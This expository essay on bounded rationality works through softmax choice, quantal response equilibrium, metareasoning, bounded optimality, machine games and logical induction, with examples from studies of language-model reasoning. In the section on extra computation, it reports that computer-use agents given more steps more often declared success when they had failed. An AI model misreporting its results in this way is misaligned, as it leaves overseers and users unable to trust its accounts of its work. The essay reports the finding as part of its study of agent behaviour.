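The first step of the proof establishes the softmax rule, with an argument that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce used in 1959. Write ψ(d) for the odds of one action over another that is worth d less. The odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. So if A is worth d₁ more than B, and B is worth d₂ more than C,

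ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

Adding differences in value therefore multiplies the odds, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). In the example, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of 2.718, so a difference of 1 must give odds of 2.718², or 7.389. With only two actions, the axiom doesn't require multiplying odds across pairs, so other formulas would satisfy it too.

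The axiom about the value of an option then implies that the bonus for choosing must be the entropy divided by β. In the example the bonus is 0.4162, so the menu is worth 0.7876 + 0.4162 = 1.2038, more than its best action. Pitis interprets the bonus as a premium for having a choice. If someone else drew the action with the same probabilities, the draw would be worth only 0.7876, but an agent that chooses for itself can still adapt.

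For a menu of n actions, the entropy version always gives a value log(n)/β higher than the information-cost version with a uniform default. The difference is 0.549 for three actions and β = 2. It is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it doesn't affect the choice from that menu, but it does affect which menus the agent seeks out. With the entropy bonus, the agent would rather enter a room with three actions worth 0, which it values at 0.549, than a room with one action worth 0.5. With the information cost, it would prefer the second room. The bonus also grows as β falls and the agent becomes more erratic. At β = 0.1, the agent values the menu in the example at about 11.5, though no action on it is worth more than 1.

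Pitis says that the axioms assume choice is valuable but don't explain why. The assumption makes sense for an agent that may learn something before it acts, but if the agent will learn nothing more, the bonus seems to reward randomness for its own sake. A designer may still want that during training, when trying different actions helps the agent learn.

### Options that are nearly the same

Suppose the best action appears on the menu twice, under two names. The exponentials are now 7.389, 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and the probability of choosing the best action under either name rises from 0.665 to about 0.80, although the agent can't do anything it couldn't do before. If the worst action appears twice instead, its probability rises from 0.090 to 0.165. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this problem in 1960.

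Pitis gives the example of a chatbot with eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule assigns the paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability and the only real alternative 9%.

People don't follow the softmax rule when some of their options are very similar. In *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), participants chose a route around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, much like the one already there. The softmax rule predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. The paper proposes a model that gives a route less weight the more similar routes there are, and this model predicted 47.5%. That is much closer, but only 37 people took part in this condition, so the result doesn't rule out that the extra routes had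 a smaller effect than softmax predicts.

The information-cost version can avoid the problem through its default policy. If the default divides the best action's one-third share between its two names, their joint probability stays at 0.665. A uniform default over all four names raises it to 0.80 again. Another repair, nested logit, groups similar actions and models the choice of a group, then of an action within it. All of these repairs require the modeller to decide which actions count as similar, which plain softmax seems to make unnecessary.

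### Games in which every player makes mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a noisy version in 1995, called quantal response equilibrium. In its usual form, every player applies the softmax rule to the expected payoffs, and correctly predicts the probabilities with which the others choose their actions. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

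Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria*, part of the documentation for a game theory program, works through a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Row wins if the choices match, and wins more for matching on heads. Column wins if they differ. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 1.114, 0 | 0, 1.114 |
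| Row plays tails | 0, 1.114 | 0.279, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays heads half the time and Column plays heads 20% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium at β = 2, Row plays heads 61.8% of the time and Column 37.2%. To check this, suppose Row expects Column to play heads 37.2% of the time. Heads is then worth 1.114 × 0.372 = 0.414 to Row, and tails 0.279 × 0.628 = 0.175. Under the softmax rule, this difference gives Row a 61.8% chance of playing heads. Heads is then worth 0.426 to Column and tails 0.688, so Column plays heads 37.2% of the time, as Row expected.

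When people played this game in an experiment, Row chose heads 52.7% of the time and Column 36.6%. The best fit, computed with Gambit, is β = 1.85, which predicts 61.6% for Row and 38.3% for Column. The prediction for Column is much closer than Nash's 20%, but the prediction for Row is further off than Nash's 50%. Overall, the noisy equilibrium fits better than Nash, but so would assuming that both players toss a fair coin, so this game is weak evidence for the model.

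Critics have objected that quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, answer that this is true only if the modeller may assume larger errors for some actions than for others. If the errors for every action are independent and drawn from the same distribution, the model allows any rate of cooperation below 50% in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but none above.

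They also describe a more demanding test, in which a group benefits if at least one member volunteers. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer, because everyone relies on the others. In the experiment, this outcome became rarer as groups grew from 3 to 12 people. Quantal response equilibrium predicts that it eventually disappears as groups keep growing, since each member has some chance of volunteering by mistake.

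A value of β that fits one game may not fit another. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, observe that people can play close to the Nash equilibrium in one game and far from it in a very similar one. Their model adds a bonus for actions that stand out, for example because the player is unlikely to regret them. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) points out that quantal response equilibrium also has the problem with duplicates. Giving Row two identical buttons for heads would change the prediction for both players.

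Language models seem to be even less uniform. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) cites evidence that their strategic choices vary with the game, the wording and the information they have about their opponents. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits this kind of equilibrium to their play but warns against treating the fitted constant as a measure of a model's rationality. It doesn't compare the constant with estimates for people.

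### What β measures

A fitted β is meaningless without a scale for the values. Multiplying all values by 100 and dividing β by 100 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so an agent with β = 2 isn't necessarily more rational than one with β = 0.02. Even on a fixed scale, β has at least three interpretations.

For Ortega and colleagues, it represents a limit on resources. The agent tries to maximise ordinary utility and runs out of time or computing power, so to an observer it looks as if it were weighing utility against information. (They don't want the agent itself to decide how long to compute, because that decision would have its own cost.)

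It can also represent a taste, as in Pitis's theorem, where 1/β is the weight the agent puts on freedom of choice. Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that the information-cost formula also describes a cautious agent. It leads to the same policy as a game against an imaginary opponent who can reduce the payoff of any action but incurs a penalty that rises steeply with the size of the reduction. The opponent most reduces the payoffs of the actions that the agent has favoured most relative to its default, so the agent protects itself by spreading its choices. Someone who takes advice from several AI systems might also commit to the rule for strategic reasons, because it encourages the systems to give more informative advice (*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, 2025).

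Economists more often treat the randomness as noise in the data, caused by influences on the choice that the researcher can't see. If independent errors from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) are added to the values, an agent that always picks the option with the highest total follows the softmax rule exactly.

Researchers can't distinguish these interpretations using choices from a single menu, but they could with other experiments. If β reflects a limit, it should rise when the agent gets more time or computing power. If β reflects a taste for choice, the agent should give something up to keep options open. In the example, Pitis's agent would give up as much as 0.047 to keep the worthless action on the menu. If β reflects unseen influences, it should rise as the researcher measures more of them. For language models, part of a fitted β may reflect the temperature setting, which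 developers can use to make the output more or less random. A later section covers what happens when researchers assume the softmax rule to infer an agent's goals.

### Computing costs and the standard that survives

Applying the softmax formula directly saves no computation, because the agent has to evaluate every action, just as it would to find the best one. Sampling saves computation only if the agent has a good default policy or a menu with plenty of good options. Planning over many steps takes about as much work as ordinary dynamic programming, with (1/β) log Σ exp(βu(a)) in place of the highest value at each choice. For games, Gambit starts from completely random play and follows the equilibrium as β rises, recalculating each player's expected payoffs along the way. This takes a lot of computation with many players, since even ten players with two actions each can produce 1,024 combinations.

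Pitis notes that with n actions and a discount factor γ, a softmax agent earns at most log(n)/(β(1 − γ)) less than the best policy, and proves that raising β never reduces the reward the agent actually earns. An agent that faces the three-action menu at every step with γ = 0.99 earns about 79 in total, compared with 100 for always taking the best action. This loss of about 21 is within the bound of 55.

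The values behind the choices are complete, transitive and continuous. Softmax choices also pass both the majority test and the mixture test for transitivity, so a modeller can reject the softmax rule if an agent's choices show a real violation of either. Under both the entropy bonus and the information cost, independence holds for chance events but fails for the agent's own choices.

However, the agent never rules out a bad action. At β = 2, it chooses an action worth 6 less than the best one about six times for every million times it chooses the best one. Small losses are a bigger weakness. If a trader keeps asking the agent to hand over 0.01 for nothing, it agrees 49.5% of the time and loses about 5 over a thousand requests. The trader can rely on this average, but no single loss is certain, so this isn't strictly a money pump. A default policy that refuses such requests 99% of the time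 would reduce the expected loss to about 0.1.

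## Counting the cost of computation

The information cost behind the softmax rule measures how far an agent departs from its default policy, which may have little to do with how long its program runs. Other models count running time or memory directly. They give the agent a consistent goal but limit its computation, so its mistakes come from what it lacked the time or memory to work out.

### When to stop looking

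Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option is now called satisficing. It is a stopping rule, and the standard an option must meet is the agent's aspiration level. The rule doesn't optimise anything by itself, because it doesn't specify how that level is set.

To choose a good level, we need to know the value of further calculation. Suppose an agent can take action A, which is worth 0.6, or action B, which has a fixed value that the agent hasn't worked out yet. As far as the agent knows, B is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. (The next section discusses how an agent should reason about such facts.) Without calculating, the agent expects 0.5 from B, so it takes A and gets 0.6.

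If it works out B first, there is a 60% chance that B turns out worse than A, and the agent still gets 0.6. There is a 40% chance that B turns out better, in which case it is worth 0.8 on average. The expected result is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

The calculation therefore raises the expected result by 0.08, so it is worth doing only if its cost is less than that. The gain minus the cost is called the value of computation. If A were worth 0.9, calculating B's worth would gain only 0.005, because B would rarely be better. The gain is largest, at 0.125, when A is worth 0.5 and the agent has no idea which action is better.

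The same numbers give the best aspiration level. If the agent can examine as many options like B as it wants, and each look reduces its payoff by 0.08, it should stop at the first option worth at least 0.6, because at that level the expected gain from another look is also 0.08. If each look reduces the payoff by only 0.02, the best level is 0.8. So satisficing can be optimal, but only for an agent that knows how much each look reduces its payoff and how good the options tend to be. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, add that such calculations keep the agent's design fixed. They find the best level for an agent that satisfices, but don't compare that agent with other kinds of program.

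### Deciding how long to think

Metareasoning means deciding how much to compute before acting. For each decision, an ideal metareasoner runs the sequence of calculations that leads to the best result after accounting for the computation used.

Looking one calculation ahead isn't enough to find that sequence. Suppose working out B costs 0.1, which is more than the 0.08 it gains. For 0.01, the agent can first check whether B's value is extreme, meaning below 0.1 or above 0.9. This check can't change the agent's choice on its own, because B is worth 0.5 on average whatever the answer. But if B is extreme, which happens 20% of the time, working it out raises the expected result from 0.6 to 0.775, a gain of 0.175 for a cost of 0.1. An agent that runs the check and works out B only if it is extreme gains 0.005 on average after all costs.

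Finding this plan took more arithmetic than many agents could do, for a gain of 0.005. This illustrates the regress objection, which is that deciding how long to think also takes thought. The agent could first work out whether planning its calculations is worthwhile, but that would take time too, and so on without end. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a chess program has a time limit for each move. The ideal metareasoner examines exactly those positions that reveal the best move before time runs out, but working out which positions those are may take far longer than examining them.

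Their answer is to optimise the program instead of each decision. A designer chooses the program before the agent starts, and its score reflects all the time it spends, including any time it spends deciding how long to think. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a program is bounded-optimal if, among all the programs that M can run, it has the highest

V(l, M, E)

where V is the average utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. Perfect rationality, by contrast, demands the best action at every moment, even if no program could find it in time. Many AI programs aim for what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, which means finding the right answer eventually. A chess program of this kind might need 10⁵⁰ times too long.

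Some program must have the highest score, so the definition can always be met. But the designer has to find that program, and a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. The regress has moved to the designer rather than disappeared. This still helps, because the designer searches only once, before the agent has to act, and every decision the agent makes can benefit from that search.

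### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple problem, in which a machine scans the postcode on a letter and chooses a bin for it. The machine has several procedures for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. If it must choose before the next letter arrives, and the designer knows exactly when that will be, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the procedure with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for its running time.

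When arrival times are unpredictable, the machine can run several procedures in turn and use the best result it has when the next letter arrives. In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds.

| Program | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.25 |
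| 7-second procedure only | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.25 |

The most accurate procedure does worse than the 5-second one because it finishes only 30% of the time. Running the 2-second procedure first makes no difference here, but if its quality were 0.3, the sequence would score 0.30 and be the best program.

They also simulated a letter sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. At its best speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. For n procedures with a total running time of L, the designer can find the best sequence in time proportional to n²L. To do so, the designer has to know how accurate each procedure is and how the arrival times vary.

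Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so a slightly faster chip can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, its worst result on a machine k times faster is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine.

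Under this standard, one program can handle every deadline. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in turn. If the deadline comes after t seconds, the first program in the series designed for at least t seconds takes less than 2t, and all the programs up to and including it take less than 4t in total. On a machine four times faster, they finish in time. A factor of four is often practical, but the definition allows any constant, including factors of a million or more that would make the program useless in practice.

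### Explaining behaviour by its costs

A designer starts from the machine and looks for the best program, while cognitive scientists often start from what people do and infer the limits that would make that behaviour sensible. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies a goal, the mental operations available and the time and effort each takes, then works out the best way to use those operations and compares it with people's behaviour.

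*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes several models of this kind. One explains the feeling of knowing a fact you can't quite recall. The feeling helps you keep searching your memory when you're likely to succeed and give up when you aren't. So the approach adds a way to use bounded optimality to make predictions about existing minds, whose programs nobody can read.

Critics object that any behaviour is optimal under some cost of computation. Taking A without working out B is optimal if the calculation costs more than 0.08, and working out B first is optimal if it costs less. A researcher who sets the cost after seeing what the agent does can therefore call either behaviour optimal, so the behaviour can't show that the claim is wrong.

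The objection is much weaker if the cost has to stay the same from one problem to the next. Suppose an agent skips the calculation when A is worth 0.6 but carries it out when A is worth 0.9. The gain from calculating is 0.08 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, so no single cost makes both choices optimal. Measuring the cost separately, for example in seconds, is better still.

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave language models a table of results and asked which two variables, out of as many as 16, determined the outcome. With more variables, the models moved from testing each pair towards crossing off the pairs that a result ruled out. On problems where each result ruled out few pairs, Qwen models mostly kept testing pairs. Hu, Roshan and Varma suggest this is optimal if maintaining a long list of pairs takes more resources than testing them. But they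 don't measure the resources either strategy uses, so they could have explained the opposite behaviour equally well.

### Do language models stop at the right time?

In language models, at least part of the cost is easy to measure, because models that reason before answering write their reasoning down. Developers can also build the cost into training. Oh and Gobet describe a method that rewards a piece of reasoning by

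log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, length is the number of tokens and γ is the price of a token. The reward is a value of computation, with accuracy as the gain. Models trained on it wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

Hu and colleagues found that models whose training hadn't penalized length also reasoned at greater length on bigger tables, and they regard this as evidence that resource rationality emerges by itself. This seems like weak evidence to me, because a program that mechanically checked every pair would also take longer on a bigger table, without any judgement about when to stop.

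A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. To find where accuracy peaks, researchers cut off a model's reasoning at different points and make it answer immediately. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open models on mathematics, science and programming questions. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy had first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below the peak. A larger share of reasoning after the peak didn't necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy. The share was largest on a set of mathematics problems, at 79%, but accuracy there fell by under 2 points. On hard science questions the share was 61% and accuracy fell by 17 points.

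*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls extra reasoning verbose if the model still gives the correct answer and harmful if it ends up with a wrong one. In models that reason about images, the paper found harmful overthinking on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers. The length of the reasoning was also a poor guide to a question's difficulty. On benchmarks reputed to be hard, the models reasoned at length about many questions they could have answered correctly with little or no reasoning.

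These studies probably overstate what better stopping could achieve, because they use the correct answers to choose the stopping point. A model that guessed independently at ten points on a four-option question would be right at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harm was more common on free-form questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. Luck could therefore explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

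A better stopping rule would have to depend on the reasoning as it unfolds. Guan and colleagues found that the wasted share differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two attempts by the same model at the same question, so a limit based on the question alone will often be wrong. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that models already have the information they need to decide when to stop, but the usual way of sampling their output hides it.

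Models do worse when they have to divide a budget between problems. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. They set one token budget for each exam and showed the models how many points each question was worth. A good metareasoner would start with the questions that offer the most points per token, but the models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. Averaged over the seven models, the correlation between a question's points and the tokens used on it was at most 0.11 at any exam length. The models did use more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 with five questions to 0.11 with twenty, when rationing mattered most.

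On the 20-question exams, giving every question an equal share of the budget would have raised scores by 5 points on average. Telling the models to plan made most of them attempt more questions but did not improve their choices. The study covered open models, the strongest from the DeepSeek-V4 family, so the best commercial models may ration their budgets better.

### When extra computation hurts

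Apart from its cost, working out B can't lower the expected result in the example, because the agent is free to ignore what it finds. Classical metareasoning assumes the same about computation in general, but the assumption fails when an agent trusts a bad calculation. Suppose the calculation produces a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with B. The agent takes B whenever the number is above 0.6, which is 40% of the time, and gets 0.5 on average when it does. Its expected result is 0.56, which is less than the 0.6 it would get without calculating, even if the calculation is free.

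In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in language model agents that can try out several actions before choosing one. Many systems use this extra computation when the model is uncertain. On a fact-checking task, uncertainty correlated positively with the benefit of the extra computation for Llama-3.1 (0.43) but negatively for Phi-3.5 (−0.16). Li and colleagues suggest that a model can be uncertain because several actions look good, in which case comparing them helps, or because it lacks information, in which case its trial runs lack that information too. Where uncertainty and similar signals were most informative, using them in the wrong direction cut the success rate by 23 to 37 percentage points.

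Longer runs can also change how an agent fails without making it succeed more often. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 15 to 100 steps improved success rates little or not at all for most of the models tested. They ran out of steps less often, but more often declared success when they had failed.

In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Meta with an agent that has a separate controller, which reviews progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the work. The controller's calls to the model count towards the budget, so the budget covers metareasoning too. They compared this agent with one that picks each step in a single call, on a task that requires rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour.

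| Model and budget | With controller | Single-call choice |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 400 calls | 56.6% | 62.7% |
| Opus 4.8, 1,200 calls | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.5, 1,200 calls | 71.5% | 63.7% |

With the small budget, the controller used calls that the task needed, but with the large budget, its benefit outweighed the calls it used. Part of the gain with GPT-5.5 may come simply from working longer, since the single-call agent stopped after using about 18% of its budget.

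### Games between machines

In a game, the other player's program is part of the environment, so limits on one player's program can change what is best for the other player. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

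Playing 100 rounds doesn't help the players cooperate if both know the number. Nothing comes after round 100, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited memory can escape this argument. He modelled them as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. A machine with two states can cooperate until its opponent defects and then defect for ever. An opponent can profit from such a machine only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which requires 100 states to keep count. A machine with 99 states can at best start defecting in round 99, which gains it 2 in that round and loses it 2 in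 the next. If both players are limited to 99 states, neither can improve on constant cooperation. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the general condition that the machines must have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

Machines can cooperate almost completely even when they can count to the last round. According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey by Joseph Halpern, Neyman showed roughly that if the machines have between n^(1/k) and nᵏ states in a game of n rounds, there is an equilibrium in which both players average more than 3 − 1/k per round. These equilibria usually make the machines follow a pattern of moves so complicated that it uses all their states. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that any noise breaks such a pattern.

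Halpern also doubts that strategies this complex explain why people cooperate. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), he proposes subtracting a penalty from players' payoffs for the memory they use, instead of capping their memory. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, counting the rounds can raise a player's payoff by at most 2 in this example. If the penalty for the memory needed to count is more than 2, and there is no penalty for remembering one move, two tit-for-tat players have no reason to change strategy.

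Penalising every state can have the opposite effect. Ariel Rubinstein (1986) studied players in a game with no fixed end who care first about their average payoff and then about using as few states as possible. If two machines cooperate from the start, neither ever uses the state that punishes defection. Each could save a state by dropping it, but then nothing would deter the other from defecting. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) explains that some equilibria still reach cooperation eventually. They disappear under Rubinstein's stricter definition, which requires each machine to be the best choice at every stage of the game. To predict whether limited agents will cooperate, a modeller therefore has to know whether the model caps memory or penalises it, and exactly what the penalty applies to.

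In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), Halpern and Rafael Pass extended the idea from automata to programs in general. They introduced machine games, in which each player chooses a program, and the player's utility depends on the result of the game and the cost of computing. A set of programs is an equilibrium if no player would gain by switching to another program.

Every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, but a machine game may have none. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors, and a program has 2 subtracted from its payoff if it randomises and 1 if it always makes the same move. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the subtraction and has less subtracted, so neither program can randomise in an equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one isn't winning and would gain by switching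 to the move that beats the other.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) explains that the problem remains even if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A program that randomises by tossing coins can't give three moves exactly equal chances within any fixed number of tosses, so it sometimes has to use more than the free steps. According to *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), an equilibrium exists if randomising is free and the relevant probabilities are computable. A small charge may not matter much in practice. If randomising costs only 0.01 more than a fixed move, two players who choose each move with equal probability are each within 0.01 of the best they could do.

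### What the agent pays and what the designer pays

A satisficing agent uses computation only on the options it examines. A metareasoning agent also uses computation to decide what to compute, so it gains only if those decisions take little computation compared with what they save. A bounded-optimal program's score already includes everything it does while it runs, so there is no further computation to count. The designer has to do the work of finding that program, and outside simple cases like the mail sorter may have to settle for one that is only better than the known alternatives.

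The designer's ranking of programs satisfies all four axioms because V is an expected utility, but the agent's own choices may violate them. For example, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.6 takes whichever of two options worth 0.7 and 0.9 it encounters first, so its choice depends on their order. A bounded-optimal program may even be vulnerable to a money pump, but if traders who exploit this become common, the environment has changed and the program may no longer be optimal.

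## Agents that cannot work out every consequence

The agent in the last section treated option B's value as random when deciding whether to work it out, even though the value was already fixed and the agent only had to calculate it. Strictly, expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent already knows the result of every calculation.

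### A bet on a digit of π

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Probably no computer could calculate that digit. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, it seems sensible to value the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.6. Standard theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit and then choose.

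This follows from the laws of probability. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is 1. "The digit is 1" is then a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies a theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 1". An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is 1. Giving the right answer any lower probability, such as one half, violates the laws of probability.

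Researchers have known about this conflict for decades. The statistician I. J. Good called the estimates that an agent makes in limited time dynamic probabilities and utilities. In a 1991 book, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald conceded that such estimates "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory". Critch and Krueger (2020) quote this passage in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*.

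A faster computer wouldn't solve the problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute probabilities that add up correctly and give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1. With such a program, one could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, each time accepting the sentence or its negation, whichever still had a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. This would produce computable, consistent answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

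The usual argument for the laws of probability is that an opponent can win money for certain from an agent that breaks them, much as a money pump exploits cyclic preferences. But an opponent who has calculated the digit can also win for certain against an agent that offers even odds on it. To be safe from every sure loss, an agent must know everything any opponent could work out.

### A market in mathematical statements

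Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weaken the ban on sure losses so that it covers only opponents who compute efficiently. They picture the agent's beliefs as prices in a market:

1. A slow but reliable process publishes more theorems each day.
2. Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability.
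3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that chooses its trades for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. Its shares are valued under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out.

The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices.

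If an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and the proof appears on day 10, a trader that buys one share a day has risked at most $5 by then. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit, so the agent isn't a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, and a theorem shows that at least one is true, one share of each costs 50 cents in total and the pair is worth at least $1.

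The condition rules out any efficient method for repeatedly winning money from a logical inductor, but it doesn't prevent every loss. Someone who happens to know one distant digit of π can still win 50 cents from the inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this condition. Roughly, the program combines the traders on a list into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and then looks for prices at which the large trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. Without this rule, a statement such as "this statement's price is below 50 cents" could have no such price. Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would be true, and sell it at any other price, because it would be false.

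Several properties of the agent's beliefs follow from the single condition, and the proofs mostly describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed:

- The price of each statement settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- The final prices obey the laws of probability, with $1 for every theorem.
- The agent learns patterns before it can prove them. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The agent eventually gives a price near $1 to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if running the program on that input takes until day 2ⁿ.
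- If no efficient method can predict distant decimal digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

For binary digits the corresponding price is 50 cents, which justifies taking the sure 0.6. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests that an agent that meets an unfamiliar program could also put a price on "this program will cooperate with me" before it finds a proof either way.

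However, a logical inductor only sets prices and doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues report that choosing the option with the highest expected utility at those prices fails, because it requires the agent to judge what would happen if it acted differently. If the agent never takes an option, bets about what would happen if it did are never tested. The agent could fix this by sometimes choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require that.

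### Hypotheses that bid for control

Their own theory models choices directly. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each, and never learns what reward the other options would have given. It has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and predict the reward for taking it.

Each round the agent makes a choice and estimates its reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

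- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has a record of tests that justifies ignoring it. A test is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction meets both conditions. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward.

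Suppose the agent chooses each round between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward that depends on a new distant digit of π. One hypothesis, Bold, recommends the digit option and promises 0.9, while another, Safe, recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. In round 100, Bold has a wealth of 1.6 and Safe has a wealth of 1.

| Round | Bold's bid | Safe's bid | Winner | Reward | Bold's wealth afterwards |
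|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Bold | 0 | 0.7 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Bold | 1 | 1.0 |
| 102 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Bold | 0 | 0.1 |
| 103 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Safe | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Bold has lost control because it didn't deliver what it promised. Safe pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back whenever it wins, so it never runs out of money.

The table leaves out a small allowance that every hypothesis receives in every round. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the i-th hypothesis on the list gets 1/(n·i²) in round n. If Bold is second on the list, it will have enough to outbid Safe again around round 740. If it loses that bet too, it can next outbid Safe around round 8,200. The tests become rarer but never stop, because each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity.

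If the sure amount varies from round to round, a more modest hypothesis becomes useful. It recommends the digit and promises 0.49, which the digit's average payoff meets. It wins when the sure amount is 0.3 and loses when it is 0.6. With hypotheses that promise ever closer to 0.5, the agent learns to take the digit when the sure amount is below 0.5 and to refuse the digit when that amount is above 0.5.

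### Lotteries and games

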